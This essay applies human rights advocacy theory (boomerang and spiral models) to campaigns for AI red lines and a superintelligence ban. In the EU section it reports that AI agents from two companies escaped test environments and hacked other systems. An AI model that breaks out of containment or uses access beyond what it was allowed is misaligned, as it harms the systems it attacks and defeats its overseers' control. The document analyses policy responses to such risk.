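Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes an abstract danger easy to imagine. It also reminds politicians that rival powers have agreed to limit a technology they both wanted, which is presumably why the organisers of the Global Call took the nuclear inspectors as a model. But the great powers kept their nuclear weapons, and defence ministers may remember that best. Anyone who doubts that AI could cause extinction will also doubt the comparison, so it is better at getting attention than at changing minds. Nuclear campaigners could also point to Hiroshima,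 and AI incidents may give AI campaigners symbols of their own.

### Holding companies to the Seoul commitments

Accountability politics means publicly measuring powerful actors against promises they have made. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies accepted language on human rights, mainly because they wanted the West to recognise Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to document their governments' violations of the accords.

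The AI companies made comparable promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others signed later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise is close to a red line, except that each company sets its own thresholds.

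In August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its AI safety commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first details of the model's safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its promises. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) applies the same kind of pressure with its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the leading companies. In the July and December 2025 editions, the best overall grade was a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

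This is probably the most promising of the four kinds of politics for AI, because outsiders can easily check whether and when a company has published a document. But the commitments are weak because they let companies withhold commercially sensitive information, and a company that sets a generous threshold can keep its word with little effort. A company can also improve its grade by publishing more while still building the systems that FLI wants to prohibit.

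Sikkink later described an "information paradox" in a 2018 volume from Dejusticia, a Colombian human rights organisation, in which the better activists document abuses, the more people conclude that activism does not work. Bad grades can have the same effect. The Seoul commitments pushed companies to publish safety frameworks, but a reader who sees only the grades would be unlikely to guess that.

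### What the networks can offer or withhold

In leverage politics, a weak group gains influence by bringing in stronger actors or by threatening something the target values. Material leverage involves money, trade or votes. In 1978 the United States held up export financing for Argentina and offered to release it if the junta admitted investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The junta agreed. Moral leverage works by shaming the target. In 1990 the Mexican government, which wanted a trade agreement and a modern image, created a national human rights commission days before it announced trade talks with the United States.

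The AI networks' material leverage lies mostly in American elections. Researchers, technology workers and other donors spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates of both parties who support stronger safeguards, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026) that the advocacy group had started a separate $15 million project to win over Republicans. Their opponents have more money; Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025.

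Public First Action has also accepted 20 million dollars from Anthropic, a company that a ban on superintelligence would restrict. Such money can help elect supporters of safety testing, but it is unlikely to elect many supporters of a ban. Researchers in the networks can put pressure on a company by refusing to work for it, and respected scientists can refuse to vouch for its safety claims. Campaigners can also seek pressure from foreign governments and markets.

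Moral leverage is harder to measure. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that researchers underrate it when they look only at how a government behaves after criticism. That government had already accepted the risk of being shamed when it acted, while others may have held back for fear of the same treatment. The same fear could restrain AI companies that have not yet crossed a red line. But shaming requires some agreement about what is shameful, and a developer who believes that careful people should build superintelligence before reckless ones do may see the work as virtuous.

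### Loss of control and the conditions for success

Keck and Sikkink found that networks were most effective against bodily harm to vulnerable people and legal inequality of opportunity. The second category, which includes the campaigns against slavery and apartheid, has little bearing on loss of control. Networks are also more likely to succeed when a short causal chain leads to somebody responsible, the network is dense, and its target is vulnerable to pressure.

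Later evidence gives the condition of bodily harm some support. Schoner (2023) studied complaints against repressive governments to the UN's human rights treaty bodies. After a ruling against them, governments briefly improved their respect for rights related to the most severe bodily abuses.

Loss of control could cause more bodily harm than any issue Keck and Sikkink studied, but it would harm everybody, at an unknown date, so campaigners cannot point to a particular group that needs protection now. Ben Lake tried to supply one before his Commons debate when he said that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can". Future generations are certainly vulnerable, but campaigners cannot collect testimony from them.

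Developers could also use the long causal chain as an excuse, saying at each step that nobody intended the result. But unlike campaigners against poverty, for example, AI campaigners can name the responsible parties in advance, because only a few companies can build frontier AI.

The network is dense enough, at least among English-speaking countries, but its most important target, the US government, is a problem. In late September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, appeared with AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the wider movement behind such a ban in the United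 States and Britain. Sanders wanted candidates to campaign on the ban (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). That would raise the issue's profile, but Republican leaders may find it easier to resist a demand that voters associate with progressive Democrats. The British campaign has so far avoided this by recruiting in every large party.

### Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

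Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a common objection to such warnings in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. But people in all groups worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

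Concern does not necessarily lead to action. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of all. The scores are not percentages of people, but their order suggests that it would be hard to build a mass movement on fear of extinction.

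Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI answer that a general dislike of AI is not enough and can do harm, because politicians under pressure will settle for half-measures. They think only people who understand that superintelligence could kill everybody will insist on a ban. They also expect that an average person needs to see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it, which a single experimental session cannot reproduce.

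The reply explains why a movement against data centres might never demand a ban on superintelligence. It does not show that extinction messages will mobilise the public, and a large part of the 50-million-dollar plan depends on this. The evidence is more favourable for legislators, who get a personal briefing, can ask questions, and have national security as part of their job. ControlAI's British statement also appeals to national security, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the campaign in London mainly in terms of security. Nobody has tested whether the 125 signed because of extinction or security.

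Parliament also responds to other arguments. In September its Joint Committee on Human Rights demanded a comprehensive AI law with statutory oversight, arguing that existing legislation could not handle the risks (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). Such a law could cover surveillance and discrimination thoroughly without addressing superintelligence, which is the half-measure ControlAI fears.

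### Why networks take up some causes and neglect others

Some causes meet Keck and Sikkink's conditions but still attract no network. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter found that a few central organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Once they adopt an issue, smaller groups, donors and diplomats take it seriously. If they decline, it usually makes no progress. Besides an issue's merits, the gatekeepers consider whether it belongs to their field, whether it would hurt their existing campaigns and who else supports it.

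One of her cases is the campaign against the circumcision of infant boys. Its supporters describe bodily harm to a vulnerable person, and the causal chain is very short, yet the major human rights organisations would not adopt it. Many people regard the practice as harmless or as a religious duty, and organisations that worked against female genital mutilation did not want people to associate the two practices.

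Clifford Bob's *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) looks at the same problem from the side of those seeking help. It describes a market in which many local movements compete for a few international supporters. Support often goes to the movements that best match the supporters' goals, methods and need for publicity, rather than to those in the greatest distress. The Ogoni, a minority in Nigeria's oil region, at first sought political autonomy and found little interest abroad. They won much more support after their leaders emphasised the pollution caused by Shell, an issue that suited Western environmental groups.

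On these accounts, we would expect the large human rights organisations to take up the red lines closest to their existing work, and broadly they have. Amnesty International started Ban the Scan, a campaign against police face recognition, in 2021, and Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign against autonomous weapons. Neither is known for campaigning against superintelligence. Both work largely by documenting abuses and interviewing victims, which they cannot do for a loss of control that has not happened. Global Partners Digital's red lines also leave out superintelligence. Individuals have more freedom, and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign.

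Bob's account also suggests that ControlAI could win these organisations over by talking less about extinction and more about, for instance, companies that escape democratic control. ControlAI refuses to dilute its message in this way, which keeps its demand clear but rules out many potential allies. Food & Water Watch joined anyway. It already opposed new data centres because of their demand for water and power, so a ban on the most ambitious AI projects fitted its work.

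## The boomerang pattern when the targets are great powers

ControlAI recruits British and Canadian legislators, but most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. A British or Canadian ban on superintelligence would matter mainly if those governments then pressed the United States and China to adopt one too. Keck and Sikkink called this kind of indirect pressure the boomerang pattern. They found it mostly in campaigns against governments far weaker than those of the United States and China.

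### From a blocked demand to outside pressure

The boomerang pattern begins when the government of one country, state A, ignores or represses a domestic group. The group sends its evidence to allies abroad, who persuade their own government, state B, or an international organisation to press state A to change. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the route as local-international-local.

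A Brazilian case shows the steps. In the early 1980s Brazil's military government was building a highway and settling farmers in the Amazonian territory of Rondônia, partly with World Bank money. Brazilian critics had little influence on the government. In 1984 the Brazilian ecologist José Lutzenberger testified before the US Congress, where American environmental groups were already campaigning against the project. Senator Robert Kasten, whose subcommittee controlled American funding for the Bank, took up the case. In 1985 the Bank suspended its payments until Brazil did more to protect the forest and indigenous land.

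The pattern works only under four conditions. State A must block the group, or at least the normal political channels must fail to settle the matter. State B must care enough to give up money or goodwill over somebody else's dispute. State B must also have leverage, meaning it can withhold something. State A must be vulnerable, meaning it would suffer from losing that thing or its good name. Brazil met all four conditions, not least because its huge foreign debts made a quarrel with the World Bank expensive.

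*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a variant in which international NGOs, blocked at the international level, start the campaign themselves and then look for local support. ControlAI's work in Canada resembles this variant more than the original. ControlAI wants a treaty and needs governments to propose one; it was not responding to a repressed Canadian group's call for help. A campaign that starts abroad is easier to dismiss as foreign, which is a serious handicap when the target is a proud and powerful state.

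### The premises applied to the United States and China

| Premise | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The government blocks domestic groups | Mostly false: campaigners have access but have not won | Largely true for independent groups |
| Another state or an international organisation cares | True for safety standards, much less so for a ban | True, but American concern is mixed with rivalry |
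| That state has leverage | Some, through the EU market and the supply of chips | Some, mainly American control over advanced chips |
| The target is vulnerable | Low | Low to medium |

American campaigners fund candidates and brief members of Congress, two of whom have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Keck and Sikkink also apply the boomerang pattern to cases where political channels exist but do not resolve the conflict, so the American case fits loosely. But foreign help is less useful to people who can vote. Lutzenberger had little influence over the generals to lose by going abroad, whereas an American campaigner can lose votes in Congress if opponents portray her as an ally of foreign governments.

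Other governments have shown limited concern about American AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures before the UN General Assembly met in September. But that same month, the British government rejected the bill to ban superintelligence. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that France intends to take part in the race to develop frontier models. A country that hopes to catch up is likely to push only weakly for limits.

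The Netherlands and Taiwan are small economies with strong leverage in theory, but neither government seems likely to cut off American AI companies to enforce a red line. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. However, both governments rely on the United States for their security, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they are exported.

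China blocks domestic groups so thoroughly that they seldom take the first step of the boomerang pattern, which is to seek allies abroad. Since 2017 foreign NGOs have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, note that 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding, so China is an extreme case of a common obstacle. The Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety can advise their government, but they cannot organise a public campaign against it.

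American restrictions on chip exports are the most obvious leverage any state has over Chinese AI. But a sanction changes behaviour only if the target believes complying will end it. The United States introduced these controls largely to keep China behind in military uses of AI, so Chinese leaders have little reason to think it would lift them if China renounced superintelligence. China may be more vulnerable to pressure on its reputation because it seeks the support of developing countries, but many of those countries want access to AI more than they want prohibitions.

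### How scientists influenced Soviet policy

Foreign scientists influenced Soviet security policy, mostly through persuasion. They did so even though the Soviet Union was at least as closed as China is now, and its security policy should have been the hardest for foreigners to influence.

Their early success concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American experts reasoned that if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them or be tempted to strike first in a crisis. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler found that a small group of American experts developed this idea, that the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union.

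Soviet scientists did not accept the argument at first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls in his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that their American colleagues "worked hard to persuade them". They did so partly at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament.

Adler points out that leaders had no experience of nuclear war between two armed states, so their expectations depended on experts' theories. Leaders are in the same position with superintelligence. But the arms control experts persuaded Washington before Moscow, and today's campaigners have persuaded neither government.

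Evangelista's study, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), looks at two Soviet decisions of the 1980s, one on nuclear testing and one on missile defence. It compares the influence of a transnational community of disarmament supporters before and after the political system opened up in 1989. The community had considerable success before 1989. Afterwards its members could promote their ideas more freely, but governments implemented fewer of those ideas. A centralised state gives outsiders few ways to influence policy, but once they have convinced the leader, hardly anyone else can stop the policy.

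In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe, as participants, the access that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had to Mikhail Gorbachev. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. After taking power, Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests from August 1985. Velikhov also led a committee of scientists that studied President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, advised against copying it and recommended cheaper ways to defeat it.

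American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground explosions. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to run joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment that July. The idea came from private scientists, not the two governments' negotiators.

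The American side moved much more slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed six more years to get enough votes in the Senate. Negotiators completed a worldwide test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

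Many observers consider the scientists' influence negligible and credit the Reagan administration with ending the Cold War, but Evangelista argues against this view in *Unarmed Forces*. An ailing economy also gave Gorbachev good reason to cut military spending. The scientists probably had more influence on which cuts he chose and how he convinced other countries that they were real than on whether he wanted to make any.

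These cases are not boomerangs in the strict sense, because no foreign government had to threaten Moscow on the scientists' behalf. They depended on an adviser with direct access to a leader who was already looking for a way out of the arms race, and on a practical method of checking compliance. Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has helped convene the International Dialogues, received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping in 2024, but this falls short of the access Velikhov had as an adviser.

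Governments can also use such contacts for their own ends. Pugwash expected scientists to attend as individuals, but Evangelista and colleagues report that the Chinese government politically controlled its delegation. The US State Department interfered too, forbidding members of an official arms control advisory board in the early 1960s from meeting Soviet scientists separately under Pugwash's auspices.

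### When criticism from abroad backfires

Campaigners who cannot get an adviser into a government's discussions can still try to shame it publicly. Human rights research suggests that the result depends heavily on who does the shaming.

In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, a UN procedure in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments criticised their strategic partners more gently than they criticised other countries, but the government under review was more likely to accept a recommendation if it came from a partner. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so the study measures diplomatic influence better than it measures changes in behaviour.

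Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) describes a problem for activists. A state's friends have the most influence over it, but they also have the most to lose by criticising it. A rival risks little by criticising, but its criticism is more likely to provoke defiance, and the rival may not mind because defiance makes the target look worse.

Jack Snyder's *Backlash against naming and shaming* (2020) explains defiance through status and emotion, drawing on psychology and sociology rather than a new statistical comparison of countries. Snyder argues that people often feel humiliated and angry when outsiders condemn their society. Politicians can win support by sharing that anger, and in the worst case they turn the condemned practice into a mark of national pride. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones's *Hostile Forces* (2022) describes a version of this in China, where state media sometimes publicise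 foreign criticism of the country's human rights record instead of censoring it, because it can rally readers behind the government.

AI seems an especially easy subject for such politics because the American and Chinese governments both boast of their progress in it, whereas few governments boast of torturing prisoners. The two countries are also each other's most powerful critics, and each has good reason to suspect that the other is calling for restraint in order to get ahead. On Terman's account, Britain, France and Japan would have a better chance than China of persuading the United States.

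### The United Nations week of September 2026

In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Donald Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he linked critics of AI to people who had warned about global warming. He called AI "super intelligence" and said that "we have to be careful", but also that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution.

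The speech turned a demand about safety into a question of who governs America, much as one would expect from Snyder's account. It does not show that foreign pressure caused the refusal, because Trump was already dismissing such warnings when they came from an American. Ten days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged developers in an essay to advance their models more slowly, and Trump then called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media, as Roytburg reports. Trump's comparison with climate change is also relevant because he has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement despite the damage to its reputation, and he is unlikely to fear similar damage over AI.

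The next day, the Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security that France had called as Council president. The Council had debated AI several times and had held an informal dialogue on it on 2 September, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). This was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

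Four people briefed the ambassadors. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detail on what each proposed.

| Speaker | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | Common definition and reporting of AI incidents; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats |
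| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests for loss of control and misuse |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory disclosure of full records of what AI agents do; more open-source AI |

Amodei's ban on using AI for biological weapons is the only outright prohibition in the table, and the Biological Weapons Convention already covers that use in substance, because it bans such weapons however a state develops them. Altman came close to a red line on development when he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. His principle resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, but a large difference is that the Statement also requires scientific consensus and public support.

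The governments disagreed in familiar ways. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also reports that the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony", and said countries should choose AI technology as they see fit.

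In a boomerang, an international organisation can take the place of state B, as the World Bank did in Rondônia. The Security Council cannot do so here because the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any resolution aimed at them. The meeting gave the campaigners' concerns a more prominent platform without giving anybody leverage.

### When the companies themselves ask for rules

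Industry usually supports the government that blocks a demand, but in September two leading American companies asked the UN for rules that their own government had refused the day before. Their position was roughly that of Lutzenberger in 1984. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

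The companies say competition traps them, since one that slowed down alone would fall behind a less careful rival. If so, outside rules would let them do what they already want. Bengio rejected this explanation, telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies which claim they would slow down if they could are able to do so. He is right that nobody forces them to race, but a company that stops alone may change little except who leads. The companies' explanation would be more convincing if they specified which binding limits they would accept and then supported those limits in Washington.

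The AI companies' record in US politics is mixed. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been a major donor to its rival, Leading the Future, which backs candidates who want lighter rules. The donation was personal, but it makes Sam Altman's appeal to the UN harder to take at face value.

Established companies can also have selfish reasons to favour rules. Licences and compulsory testing cost a rich company relatively little and may keep new competitors out. Delangue, who warned the Council that power was concentrating in a few companies, has a different commercial interest because Hugging Face hosts open models. Self-interest may explain why the companies talk about standards and reporting more readily than about prohibitions, though it doesn't make their proposals wrong.

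The campaign against ozone-depleting chemicals shows how industry support can matter. In 1986 American producers, most prominently DuPont, began to back international limits on chlorofluorocarbons. They feared that Congress or the courts would otherwise impose limits on them alone, and DuPont could hope to sell substitutes. The US government then pressed other countries for a treaty, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

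The AI companies face little threat of strict federal legislation at home, and their government is resisting international rules rather than promoting them. The companies could sell weaker AI systems instead of superintelligence, but investors have paid for much more than that. Their testimony is therefore more useful as information than as a sign that industry resistance is over. When developers tell ambassadors that they could lose control of AI, a government can no longer easily say that only outsiders believe in that risk.

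### Access to the European market

The EU can influence American companies without persuading the US government, because it can set conditions for selling in Europe. A company that meets those conditions may follow them everywhere if running two versions of a product costs too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month, because their AI agents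 had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

This leverage suits some red lines much better than others. A European regulator can keep a surveillance product off the market, or demand evidence that a model cannot copy itself before people in Europe use it. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. A sales ban would deter a company even less if it trained superintelligence only for its own use. If a company broke a ban on development, the EU could punish its other business but would have no clear legal power over the development itself.

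Companies can also withhold products from Europe. In 2024 Meta kept a version of its Llama models out of the EU because it considered the rules too unpredictable. A company that does this loses sales, but European businesses also lose access to a new model, and they may complain to Brussels rather than to Meta. Chinese developers that release their models' weights are even harder for European regulators to reach. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but anyone could still download the model and run it elsewhere.

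The American government can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If he made a similar threat over a limit on AI, the EU would have to decide how much of its trade to risk for that limit. It would then be back in the contest between states that relying on market access was supposed to avoid.

### Pressing the companies without their governments

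Campaigners can bypass governments and press companies through customers, staff and investors. The best-known precedent is the boycott of Nestlé, which began in 1977 over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. In 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a code against such marketing by 118 votes to one, with the United States opposed. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984, although the United States had never endorsed it. Activists resumed the boycott in 1988 because they considered the company in breach.

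AI companies are open to similar pressure in some respects. There are few of them, they compete for a small number of skilled researchers, and their leaders have publicly admitted the danger. Bengio's argument that the race is a choice gives a company's staff and investors a reason to ask it to choose differently. A boycott would be harder to organise than the one against Nestlé, because much of the companies' revenue comes from business customers, and most consumers cannot tell which model runs inside a product they use.

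The state can also push a company to drop its red lines. Anthropic set red lines on use when it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. After Amodei's essay in September, Trump wrote that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name. Other company heads will have noticed how the government treated Amodei and his company.

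Chinese companies are harder still to pressure. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were invited to make statements to the Security Council, but all three executives who briefed it run American companies. Western campaigners can find few customers, employees or shareholders to help them press a Chinese developer, and Chinese citizens who tried to organise a boycott would face the same restrictions as any other independent group. An American company that gave in to its critics could therefore say, with some justification, that nobody was putting the same pressure on its Chinese competitors.

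## The spiral model and what states concede in AI safety declarations

A government under pressure can refuse outright, as the United States did at the UN in September 2026, but many governments sign something instead. Since November 2023, states have signed a series of international declarations on AI safety, none of which prohibits anything. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink presented the spiral model, which describes what such signatures can lead to. It builds on the boomerang pattern but follows a government through repeated rounds of pressure, in five phases, from violating a norm to complying with it.

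### Five phases, from repression to compliance

In the spiral model's repression phase, a government abuses its citizens and suppresses information about the abuse. Chile under General Augusto Pinochet was one of the original cases, and the phase began there with the coup of 1973. In *Introduction and overview*, which opens the 2013 sequel to the book, Risse and Ropp restate the model and note that this phase tends to last a long time because outsiders know too little to accuse anybody.

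Denial begins once a network has collected enough evidence to make accusations. The government rejects the criticism and usually denies that foreigners have any right to judge it. In July 1975 Pinochet cancelled a visit by UN investigators at the last moment. Risse and Ropp nevertheless consider the denial phase crucial, because a government that argues with its critics has started to discuss its conduct.

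Tactical concessions come next. These are small steps that a government takes to relieve pressure without being persuaded, such as releasing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. Pinochet dissolved his secret police in 1977 but replaced it with a similar agency, and in 1978 he let the UN investigators into the country.

In the fourth phase, prescriptive status, the government accepts the norm as valid. It ratifies treaties, changes its laws, creates institutions to hear complaints, and routinely refers to the norm in official business. Chile's elected government did much of this after 1990, when it ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and set up a truth commission. The last phase, rule-consistent behaviour, is sustained compliance.

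Risse and Sikkink argue in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices* that calculation dominates the early phases, argument and persuasion matter more later, and habit and institutions complete the process. A government can therefore start without conviction, and its reasons change as the process continues.

Chile's government changed, however, between its concessions and its acceptance of the norm. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, report that an authoritarian country's record almost always improved through regime change and democratisation, with Morocco as the one exception among the original cases. AI campaigners are not seeking regime change, so they need existing governments to accept the norm, which is how the model has worked least often.

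### How a cheap promise can trap a government

A government that signs a declaration to quieten its critics gives them a text to quote. When it next breaks the norm, it can no longer say that the norm does not apply, so it has to deny the facts or plead an exception. Either way, it accepts that the norm is valid, and its critics then ask for evidence or for the limits of the exception. Scholars call this process self-entrapment. Concessions also help people inside the country, because a released prisoner can organise and a signed treaty makes it harder to call a protest treason.

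Risse and Ropp describe this phase as precarious. A government that sees its opponents gaining strength may make more concessions, or it may crack down. Statistical studies have confirmed that ratifying a human rights treaty does not in itself lead to compliance, and some researchers found that abuses grew worse after ratification. Risse and Ropp answer that they never expected ratification to work without continuous pressure at home and from abroad.

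The same logic may apply to AI statements. In September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a statement that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". If a Canadian legislator asked him whether a company may train a system that it cannot reliably switch off, he could hardly answer that control does not matter. He could say that the company has the system under control, and the argument would then be about evidence. He could also reply that he signed a general principle and never agreed to ban anything, which is easier to argue when the promise is vague.

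### What the 2013 volume added

In the sequel, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, Risse and Ropp concede that the first book said too little about how a government moves from commitment to compliance. The contributors therefore specified conditions that make this step more likely, and Risse and Börzel summarise five.

Which kinds of pressure work depends partly on regime type. Courts and public shaming work better on stable democracies, where respect for rights is already part of how officials see themselves. Sanctions or rewards may offend a democracy but may be among the few things an autocracy responds to. The state's capacity also matters, because a government that does not control its police cannot stop them from torturing people, even if it sincerely wants to, and needs help more than criticism.

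Compliance is also easier when few people have to carry it out. According to the political scientist Beth Simmons, states comply relatively well with the norm against the death penalty partly because central authorities carry out executions, which makes them easy to monitor. A promise is harder for a state to keep if companies or private citizens have to change what they do.

The last two conditions divide vulnerability, which the boomerang pattern also requires, into two kinds. Material vulnerability is to economic or military pressure, while social vulnerability depends on how much an actor cares about its standing in a group. A company with a famous brand may have both, as Shell found when consumers boycotted it over abuses in Nigeria. Risse and Börzel correct the original model by adding that some actors are respected enough to tell a rival story that others believe, which protects them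 against shaming.

After the attacks of September 2001, the American government narrowed its definition of torture. Sikkink (2013) examined this case in *The United States and Torture*, a chapter in the sequel to the book that introduced the spiral model. The United States had ratified the UN convention against torture in 1994 and made torture abroad a crime, so it had reached a late phase of the spiral. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA used waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, on prisoners. For a time, the government persuaded many people that the prohibition did not fully apply to suspected terrorists.

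The original model did not account for such a relapse, because it assumed a core of democracies that keep the norm and teach it to others. The pressure that reversed the policy was largely domestic. The legal advice leaked in 2004, Congress prohibited cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, the Supreme Court ruled against the government in 2006, and President Obama ended the interrogation programme in 2009. Foreign criticism probably helped, but American institutions had the power to make the government stop.

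China has made concessions on human rights for decades without accepting much of the norm. In September 1993, nine days before the vote on the host of the 2000 Olympics, it released its best-known dissident, Wei Jingsheng. Sydney won, and the police detained Wei again the following spring. In 1998 China signed the UN treaty on civil and political rights, but it has never ratified it. Risse and Börzel doubt that sanctions alone could move China from commitment to compliance.

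The two countries that fit the model worst are also home to the leading AI companies.

### From governments that abuse people to governments that host companies

The five phases can be translated to AI, but only roughly.

| Phase | Government that abuses its citizens | Government that hosts AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Kidnaps or tortures opponents and hides it | Sets no limits, while companies hold most of the evidence about risk |
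| Denial | Rejects foreign judgement | Calls the danger invented, or rejects foreign control of AI |
| Tactical concessions | Releases prisoners, signs a treaty | Signs a declaration, founds a testing institute |
| Prescriptive status | Changes its laws, hears complaints | Writes a red line into law and gives a regulator power to enforce it |
| Rule-consistent behaviour | Stops the abuse for good | Ensures that no developer crosses the line |

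Applying the spiral model to AI requires, first, a different starting point. The model describes how a state comes to obey a norm that others already hold, but most AI red lines are still at the emergence stage. Human rights networks could cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly had adopted in 1948 with Chile's vote. No comparable standard exists for frontier AI, so a government that lets a company pursue superintelligence has no violation to admit or excuse.

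The spiral model also depends on states that already follow a norm and can urge others to adopt it. In the 1980s, some democracies mostly respected the rights they promoted. No state has renounced superintelligence, so none can ask others to follow its example, and some of the governments that call for control also want frontier companies of their own.

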